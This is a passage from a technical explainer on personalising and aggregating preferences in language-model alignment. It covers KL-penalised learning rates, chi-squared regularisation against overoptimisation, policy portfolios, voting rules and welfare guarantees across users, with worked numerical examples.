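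A limited search found no work since 2023 that asks users to compare whole policies of a KL-regularised language model. MPG-DPO comes closest. It combines a KL-regularised objective with user-specific weights, but its users compare pairs of responses. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies small portfolios of language models and cites Shao and colleagues. *Which Preferences to Train On?* defines the vector of a language model's expected returns on each objective, which policy comparisons would need.

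### How fast the learner improves

The quadratic bound also explains why learning from response comparisons can look faster under a penalty. An estimate of w from n noisy answers typically has an error proportional to 1/√n. If the loss grows linearly with this error, it also falls as 1/√n, so the number of answers needed to reach a loss of ε is proportional to 1/ε². If the loss grows with the square of the error, it falls as 1/n, and the number needed is proportional to 1/ε.

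Wu and colleagues prove the 1/ε rate for a learner that fits a reward to a fixed dataset and uses the best penalised policy for that reward, without adjusting the reward for uncertainty. Earlier methods with the same rate made cautious adjustments, which take much more computation. When the learner collects data as it learns, total penalised regret over T rounds grows as log T, whereas √T is the best possible rate in standard reinforcement learning. In simulations with six possible responses, the simple learner did about as well as learners that explored deliberately, though its total regret was slightly higher.

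The constant in the bound grows exponentially with 1/β, so the fast rate guarantees little when the penalty is light. Suppose the learner must choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions with values between 0 and 1, one of which is correct, and the responses in the data come from the reference policy. To guarantee a penalised loss of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 120,000 comparisons at β = 1, 1.8 million at β = 0.5 and 78 trillion at β = 0.1.

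Part of this growth is unavoidable. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some reference policies, any learner restricted to responses from the reference needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the permitted length of w/β. These reference policies rarely give the responses that matter.

Sampling new responses from the improving policy helps with poor coverage. Kim and colleagues find that the total number of samples needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε) for online DPO, against 1/ε² for any offline learner, where ε is the distance to the target policy. With noisy answers, the logarithmic rate presumably applies while poor coverage is the main obstacle. For a single pair of responses, n noisy answers cannot determine the reward gap more precisely than about 1/√n, however the learner draws its samples.

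Learning is even faster when only the top-ranked response is scored, as in Kang's user-diversity theorem. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* proves that the expected loss by this measure falls exponentially with the size of a fixed dataset.

The same answers can produce both rates. Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives Ana the short answer and the kind answer equally often, and β = 1. Her optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the short answer 73% of the time, which is also how often she picks it. The learner's best estimate of this policy gives each answer as often as she chose it in the past.

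| Ana's answers | Average loss, whole policy scored | Average loss, only the top response scored |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.0066 |
| 101 | 0.005 | 0.0000004 |

After 101 answers, the learner has almost certainly identified which reply she prefers, but its estimate of the 73% is still off by a few points.

The result depends on the clear gap between the replies. If Ana preferred the short reply by only 0.05, the majority of 101 answers would favour the wrong reply about 40% of the time. The average loss from always giving the top-ranked reply would be 0.02, four times the whole policy's loss of 0.005. This is why Kang's proof needs the margin assumption.

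Kang's simulations use the same kind of problem as Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six responses. Online, the top-ranked response was almost always correct well before round 100, and total regret then levelled off. With fixed datasets of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale). But the program drew random problems until the best response led by at least 0.2 in all 20,000 contexts, which took 47 draws. If clear margins are this rare with six responses, they are unlikely to be common among a language model's possible replies.

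Penalised regret excludes what the user loses when the model is kept near the reference, and the top-response measure doesn't account for the model's randomness. As a result, neither includes a loss when the real travel assistant, tuned to Ana at β = 1, gives her preferred answer only 40% of the time. The top-response measure suits a system that generates many replies and delivers the one with the highest score, but such a system is also the most vulnerable to errors in the learned reward.

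### Too weak against rare mistakes

Designers use a KL penalty partly to limit the harm from those errors, but Huang and colleagues prove that the penalty can be too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which a model's true quality falls during training while its learned reward keeps rising.

Suppose the reference gives a certain bad reply once in a million times, so the dataset probably contains no example of it. A policy that gives this reply 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 from the reference, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the change. With β = 0.1, the best penalised policy gives the reply about 1% of the time if its learned reward is 0.92 higher than that of all the others, and 77% of the time if it is 1.5 higher.

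Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with one based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1,$$

which grows with the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm. The policy that gives the bad reply 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 100. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 0.1, a reply overrated by 1.5 stays below one in 100,000.

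The χPO algorithm combines the KL and χ² divergences. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio between the policy and the reference with the ratio plus its logarithm.

The expectation in the formula also measures *coverage*, or how well responses from the reference represent a policy, with lower values meaning better coverage. It is 5 for a policy that always gives Ana the short answer, which the reference gives one time in five, and a million for a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million reply. Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on the coverage of that policy alone. For methods without such caution, the amount typically depends on the worst-covered policy the learner might choose. They also note that collecting new feedback during training reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive.

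The later result of Wu and colleagues is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues because they judge the learned policy against different policies. Wu and colleagues show that a learner with an ordinary KL penalty and no allowance for uncertainty still learns quickly, but they compare its policy only with the best penalised one, which can differ from the reference by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Huang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy, by true reward and without a penalty. To compete with a policy far from the reference, a KL-regularised learner needs a small β, which makes the number of preference comparisons in Wu and colleagues' bound enormous. A heavy KL penalty keeps learning safe but limits how far the policy can adapt to the user.

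### Too strong against the user's wishes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, that the penalty preserves the reference model's tendencies even when a user dislikes them. In their example, the reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user's reward is 2 for the neutral reply and 1 for the left-leaning one. At β = 1, training on her true reward raises the share of neutral replies to only 23%, giving her an average reward of 1.23.

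At the penalised optimum, the reward determines how much a response's probability changes from the reference, not the probability itself. Halpern and colleagues point out that how strongly training favours a response therefore depends on the reference as well as on the learned reward. Ana and Ben have equally strong preferences, but at β = 1 Ben gets his favourite answer 92% of the time and Ana gets hers 40% of the time, because the reference already produces Ben's favourite more often than Ana's. To reach 92%, Ana would need a reward gap of 3.8 instead of 1.

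Wang and colleagues propose training on a deliberately exaggerated reward. In the political example, replacing rewards of 2 and 1 with 3 and 0 raises the probability of the neutral reply to 69% and the user's average true reward to 1.69. They treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward between 0 and a limit B, and the language model then responds with the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. The limit is meant to prevent the exaggeration from causing overoptimisation, and they prove that it bounds the KL divergence from the reference.

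They also prove that the best choice uses a threshold for each prompt, giving B to every reply whose true reward is above it and 0 to every reply below it. The right threshold equals the average true reward of the resulting policy. To estimate it, the system samples replies from the reference model, scores them, and runs a bisection search. With B = 3, the rewards of 3 and 0 in the example are already optimal.

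In tests that steered a fixed model while it generated text, the method won or tied against each alternative more than 66% of the time on average, with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure is harder to interpret because it combines wins and ties.

Exaggerating the reward makes the method less tolerant of small errors in w. In the earlier example of two replies that differ by 0.05, suppose the learner is wrong about which is better. With B = 3 and β = 1, the better reply's share falls from 95% to 5% instead of from 51% to 49%, and the user loses 0.045 of true reward instead of 0.00125. The method also uses the learned reward to decide which replies lie above the threshold. A reply whose learned reward is far too high gets no more than B, but that is the same boost given to a reply the user really likes.

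### The penalised preference between policies

Nash learning from human feedback applies the penalty to win rates. With P(π ≻ π′) for the win rate of π against π′, the KL-regularised preference is

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL term penalises each policy for its own distance from the reference, and π is preferred if its penalised preference exceeds one half. For example, an assistant that always gives Ana the short answer wins 68% of her votes against the current one, but has a KL divergence of 1.61 from it. If the current assistant is the reference, the always-short one has a penalised preference of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and narrowly wins, but it loses at any β above about 0.115.

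Wu and colleagues credit Munos and colleagues, among others, with showing that the game based on this preference has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose the same policy. That policy has the familiar form, with the chance of winning in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, so the strength of a user's preference has a limited effect. If two equally likely replies have a reward gap of 1, the better one wins 73% of the votes. At β = 1, the equilibrium gives that reply 56% of the time. Doubling w raises this to 59%, and even a user who always votes for the same reply gets it only 62% of the time. At β = 0.23, these three shares rise to 73%, 84% and 90%. A value of β chosen for reward-based training therefore has a different effect here.

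The 1/ε rate of Wu and colleagues extends to this objective, but with a much larger constant. The best earlier guarantee for this objective was 1/ε². For 1,000 candidate preference models, β = 1 and the same accuracy as before, the bound rises from about 120,000 comparisons to 95 million. The penalised preference ranks whole policies, but the learner calculates it from comparisons in which the user judges only single responses.

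## Serving several users at once

A developer with many users can train a policy for each of them, train a few policies and give each user the most suitable one, or train one policy for everybody. If we ignore the KL penalty, Ana and Ben each get 2.5 from a policy of their own. If they share a policy that gives the short answer with probability p, it is worth 1.5 + p to Ana and 2.5 − p to Ben, so they average 2 whatever p is. If a third user, Finn, weighs brevity and warmth equally, he values both answers at 2. Ana's policy and Ben's suit him equally well, so two policies are enough to give all three users the highest value they can get.

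Training a policy for each user gives the closest fit, but *Many Preferences, Few Policies* points out that every user must supply preference data, which may be noisy or go out of date. If each user also needs separate fine-tuning, the computation required grows with the number of users. Users could set their own weights instead, but someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like how a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 behaves.

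Giving everyone a separate policy also has drawbacks. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) add in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a shared policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

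### A few policies that cover everyone

A policy trained for one set of weights is often nearly as good for similar weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* uses this fact in an algorithm called PALM, which builds a *portfolio*, a small set of policies that contains a near-best one for every possible user. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be the value of policy π for weights w, minus any penalty for departing from the reference, and let opt(w) be the highest value any policy can reach. The portfolio P must satisfy

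$$\max_{\pi \in P} J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}(w) - \delta$$

for every w whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. PALM works in three stages:

1. It lays a grid over the possible weights.
2. It trains a policy for one grid point at a time, and stops when it can show that the policies it already has are good enough for all the others.
3. It removes any policy that the rest make unnecessary.

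Suppose the travel assistant can also give a balanced reply that scores 2.4 for both brevity and warmth. Let t be the weight on brevity, and suppose PALM starts with the extremes, t = 1 and t = 0. It gets one policy that is always short and one that is always kind, each worth 3 at its own extreme but only 2 at t = 0.5.

PALM can bound the best value at t = 0.5 before training a policy there. Each policy's value is a straight line in t. The best value at each t is the highest of these lines, so it forms a convex curve. Between two known points, that curve cannot rise above the straight line joining them, which is at 3 when t = 0.5. With a tolerance of 10%, a value of 2 is too far below this bound, so PALM trains a policy for t = 0.5 and finds the balanced one, worth 2.4.

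The upper bound at t = 0.3 is now 2.64, and the balanced policy's value of 2.4 is 91% of that. This point and its mirror image at t = 0.7 are the hardest to cover, so PALM can stop with three policies. With a tolerance of 20%, it would still train all three but keep only the balanced one, which always reaches at least 80% of the bound.

The grid needs finer steps for small weights. On an evenly spaced grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest point to (0.95, 0.05) may be (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the smaller weight. PALM instead uses steps that grow in proportion to the weight, starting from a smallest non-zero value α. Without that smallest value, the grid would need ever more points near zero.

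For d objectives and a proportional step set by μ, the main theorem limits the portfolio's size to

$$|P| \le d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1},$$

with ε at most 2μ and δ at most $3d\alpha R_{\max} + 2\mu f_{\max}$. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward any policy can collect over all objectives, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty any policy can incur. The bound doesn't depend on the number of users. It is also very loose. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, it allows about 1,100 policies for two objectives and 680 million for four.

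In the experiments, a handful was enough. The table describes the largest portfolio for each task.

| Task | Objectives | Grid points | Policies computed | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The researchers compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights. Judged by the largest proportional loss over a set of test weights, PALM did better than these baselines or about as well on every task. The comparison favours PALM, which computed 11 or 12 policies on HelpSteer and kept five, while the baselines computed only five. PALM's own grid still generally did better when the researchers gave an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning, with a similar amount of training.

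Evenly spaced weights can produce a redundant policy. On the question of whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the safety model's response at weights (0.5, 0.5) was almost identical to its response at (0, 1). PALM instead chose (0.70, 0.30), which produced a clearly different response.

From HelpSteer's 19 reward scores, the researchers chose four that overlapped little. The portfolios built from these four lost only moderately more when the test weights covered all 19. But reward models supplied every score, so the experiments do not show whether people would find the portfolios adequate. The guarantee also applies only to weights that sum to one, so under a KL penalty the portfolio covers only one strength of preference.

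A portfolio makes it practical to ask people to compare whole policies. A user who can judge policies reliably needs only four comparisons to find the best of five in a knockout, and she can try each policy on her own prompts before choosing.

### One policy chosen by vote

If everyone must share one policy, the simplest rule is to add up their rewards and maximise the total. But the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards. If Ben's rewards double, always giving the kind answer maximises the total, even though his ranking of policies has not changed. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) therefore uses voting rules that depend only on how each user ranks the policies.

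Ranking every policy is impractical because even the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues instead represent a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A user's value is linear in the frequencies, so the policies she likes less than a given one lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. Her score for the policy is that side's share of the polytope's volume, which is the chance that she prefers the policy to one drawn at random from the polytope. Rescaling her rewards doesn't move the cut, so her score stays the same.

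Suppose three users share an assistant with three possible replies to a prompt, and each user values a different reply at 1 and the other two at 0. The possible policies form a triangle. The policies that give a user's favourite reply more than a fraction v of the time form a smaller triangle, with sides 1 − v times as long and therefore (1 − v)² times the area. A policy that gives her favourite exactly a fraction v of the time scores 1 − (1 − v)², which is the fraction of the full triangle outside the smaller one.

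| Policy | Users' scores | Borda total | Approvals at 50% | Approvals at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first reply | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| First and second, half the time each | 75%, 75%, 0% | 1.50 | 2 | 2 |
| Each reply a third of the time | 56%, 56%, 56% | 1.67 | 3 | 0 |

The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total score, which is the equal mix. Under approval voting, a user approves of any policy that scores at least a given threshold, and whether the rule protects a minority depends on that threshold. The equal mix wins with a threshold of 50%, but at 75% an even mix of two replies wins and the third user never gets her favourite.

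Alamdari and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the lowest score as high as possible. They prove that some policy always scores at least 1/e, or about 37%, with every user. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity achieves this without any information about preferences, and an algorithm can search for a better one. (Their example of a case where no policy does better uses users who each like one action, and there the lowest score can reach 63% as the number of actions grows. The limit of 37% requires users who each dislike one action.)

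Some of these rules are hard to compute. Approval voting is NP-hard for thresholds above 7/8, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the difficulty of the Borda rule is unknown. Alamdari and colleagues use integer programming for both.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. Each user cares about some of the warehouses, and they drew the scale of each user's penalties at random. The table gives the Gini index of the users' returns, where 0 means everyone does equally well.

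| Rule | 5 users, one warehouse each | 10 users, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Best result for the worst-off user | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest minimum score | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The first two rules do badly partly because they use the users' returns on their original, arbitrary scales. The researchers rescaled each user's returns to run from 0 to 1 before measuring fairness, but did not try maximising the total of the rescaled returns.

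Counting volume would be hard to apply to a language model, because nearly all of its possible replies are useless. If the three users' assistant had 1,000 possible replies and the other 997 were worthless to everyone, a policy that gave a user her favourite only 1% of the time would score 99.996% with her. Almost any sensible policy would score nearly 100% with every user, so the votes would barely distinguish one policy from another.

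### Welfare guarantees

Nash learning also produces one policy for everyone. No other policy beats it on average, but it may please many people slightly and hurt a few badly. The *distortion* of a method measures how much average utility can be lost this way. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any fixed mix of responses could achieve to the average utility the method achieves.

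Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, build on a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a Bradley–Terry model in which the log-odds of a choice are s times the difference in utility. With unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

$$c = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{e^s+1}{e^s-1},$$

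and no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee less. When s = 1, the policy achieves at least 92% of the best average utility. The guarantee drops to 48% at s = 4 and 20% at s = 10. It gets worse as choices become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

The bound follows from the shape of the choice curve. Let G be users' gains in utility from replacing the Nash policy with a rival, and L their losses, each averaged over all cases. Gains add to the rival's winning margin and losses subtract from it, but the effect per unit of utility varies by up to a factor of c along the curve. Since the rival doesn't win on average, G is at most cL. Users cannot lose more utility than the Nash policy gives them, so L is at most that policy's average utility W. The rival's average utility is therefore W + G − L ≤ W + (c − 1)L ≤ cW.

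This guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so a subgroup may do much worse. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can solve the problem separately for each. But one person may be young, an expert and a parent, and K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K combinations, each with little data.

Brodkey and colleagues propose GLHF, which keeps one mix of responses per group and gives each user a weighted blend of her groups' mixes. Each new user makes one comparison, which updates all her groups. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion bound, measured against the best fixed mix for that group. If a group's members share a favourite response, and the KL limit allows a policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

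The amount of data needed is large, although it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With four responses, six groups and 3,000 users, the error term for a group containing half the users is 1.25. The largest possible winning margin is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out with that much data.

The method still worked well on a dataset of about that size. Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person in the training set. They defined six overlapping groups, one of which contained everyone, and tested the policies on held-out ratings. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion of the worst-served group.

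| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the utility that the best fixed mix would have given it, compared with about 93% at 1.08. For the coffees, choosing at random served the worst-served group better than either method that learned one mix for the whole population. The simulated choices always followed the ratings, but the advantage of using groups remained when the researchers added noise. However, the researchers used data they had set aside to choose the groups, partly for their unusual tastes, and groups with more typical tastes would gain less.

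### When comparisons carry no user label

GLHF requires data on which groups each person belongs to. Many preference datasets record only which response won, and collecting more data of the same kind cannot recover the missing information.

In the earlier population, where 60% of users prefer the short answer by 2 and 40% prefer the kind one by 4, the short answer wins 54% of comparisons but has the lower average reward. In a second population, everyone prefers the short answer by 0.14, so it again wins 54% of comparisons but now has the higher average reward. Comparison data that doesn't identify users looks the same in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn how responses rank by average reward without information about who made each comparison.

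Standard training instead ranks responses by their Borda count, so the top-ranked response can depend on which alternatives the developer included in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that choosing different alternatives could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

Asking the same person about the same pair twice recovers part of the missing information. In the first population above, a person picks the short answer both times in 47% of cases, compared with 29% in the second. Repeated answers make it possible to estimate how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance to make an approximate correction to DPO.

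An exact method needs an answer from every type of user for every pair, and learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. This works because the odds of all types choosing one response rather than all choosing the other are the product of each type's odds, which depends on the sum of their reward gaps. If two types have gaps of 2 and −4, they agree only 13% of the time, but the odds when they agree are e⁻² to 1, as they should be for a total gap of −2. With more than three types, Shirali and colleagues prove that any loss function that trains a policy directly from such data and reaches the right answer must ignore every disagreement. A developer who wants to use all the data can train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the comparisons.

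The exact method was tested on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised the trained policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the test redrew the simulated votes for each pair until they were unanimous, so it did not account for the data lost in discarded answers.

Even without labels, a developer can learn what share of people prefer one response to another. Halpern and colleagues train a small set of weighted reward functions so that, for a pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response matches the share of people who prefer it. They call this *pairwise calibration*. The developer can then train one policy per reward function.

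A small set can be enough for the same reason that a small opinion poll can be. If we could draw k people at random and copy their preferences, the squared error in any share would average at most 1/(4k), which is at most 0.01 for 25 people. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. Their training method fits one reward model to the observed shares, fits the next to the remaining error, and readjusts the weights each time.

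On four datasets with several ratings per comparison, sets of two to four reward models matched the share of raters preferring each response better than any single reward function that always picks its higher-scoring response. That baseline is weak because it can only predict shares of 0% or 100%. A single Bradley–Terry reward can predict a 60–40 split, but it cannot supply separate policies for the two groups.

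The reward functions may not correspond to real people. Suppose half of all users prefer short answers about cancellations and half prefer formal answers about hotels. These could be the same people or entirely different ones, and the share of users who prefer each option in a pair would be the same either way. A calibrated set could therefore contain a combination of tastes that nobody has.

It can still be useful for steering. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing the policy whose description best matches what a user says she wants, or letting her choose. Her choice adds information about her that the anonymous data lacked. The developer also doesn't have to work out whose preferences are stronger, since that matters only when people must share a policy.

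### Dividing a limited number of questions

If users will answer only a limited number of questions in total, the developer has to decide whom to ask. For example, 2,000 answers could come from asking 2,000 people once or 1,000 people twice. Asking 2,000 people gives a more precise estimate of the share who prefer each response. If each person is asked twice, the developer can also learn how much people differ, which they need to know before deciding whether one policy is enough.

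When each user has a separate policy, splitting the questions equally between users is rarely best. Under a KL penalty, the loss from fitting a user's weights to n answers is roughly c/n, where c is larger for users whose weights are harder to learn or matter more to the result. Suppose one user has c = 1, another has c = 4, and they can answer 30 questions between them.

| Division of questions | First user's loss | Second user's loss | Total |
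|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 6 and 24 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The total is lowest when the number of questions is proportional to the square root of c. The worst-off user benefits most when the number is proportional to c. As with the voting rules, the developer has to choose between average welfare and equality. Since c is unknown at first, the learner would have to estimate it from early answers.

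Small groups pose a similar problem. In GLHF's guarantee, the main error term falls with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. If a group makes up 5% of users and the developer recruits at random, that term is about 4.5 times as large for the group as for the whole population. Recruiting more of the group's members shrinks the term, but the developer must then reweight the answers to estimate what the whole population wants.

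GLHF can also draw one response in each comparison from its current policy instead of choosing both at random. For six responses, its guarantee then requires a third as many comparisons.

With a portfolio, the learner can stop questioning a user once every weighting consistent with her answers leads to the same policy, so it doesn't need her exact weights. In the travel example with three policies, anyone whose weight on brevity is between 0.3 and 0.7 should get the balanced one. Two reliable answers are enough to identify such a user, one comparing the balanced policy with the always-short policy and one comparing it with the always-kind policy.

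### Choosing between the three

Some deployments allow only one policy. The warehouse inspector can't follow a different schedule for each user, and an assistant that writes one notice for everybody can't tailor it to each reader. The developer then has to decide whether one person's reward can be compared with another's. Shirali and colleagues think the average reward is the natural goal, and prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on details the users' choices don't determine. Alamdari and colleagues reject such sums because they see no common scale for the rewards. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a scale of sorts, but that scale favours careful people over distracted ones.

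Where users can have different policies, the choice between a portfolio and separate policies depends on how much they disagree and how many questions they will answer. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, a policy fitted to Ana's own answers fell short of her best policy by an average of 0.062 after 9 answers and 0.021 after 25. Suppose a portfolio contains a policy within 0.03 of her best, and she can find it after a few comparisons. The portfolio is then better for her after 9 answers, and a policy of her own is better after 25. Someone who asks the assistant one question a month may never give enough answers to benefit from a separate policy, while a daily user could do so within weeks.

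A developer can estimate these quantities with a pilot study. Several hundred users would each answer a few dozen questions, some of them repeated, and then rate replies from a shared policy, their best match in a portfolio, and a policy fitted to their own answers. If every group rates the shared policy almost as highly as the others, extra policies add little. If users rate their portfolio matches as highly as the fitted policies, the developer can inspect and safety-test five models instead of one for every user.
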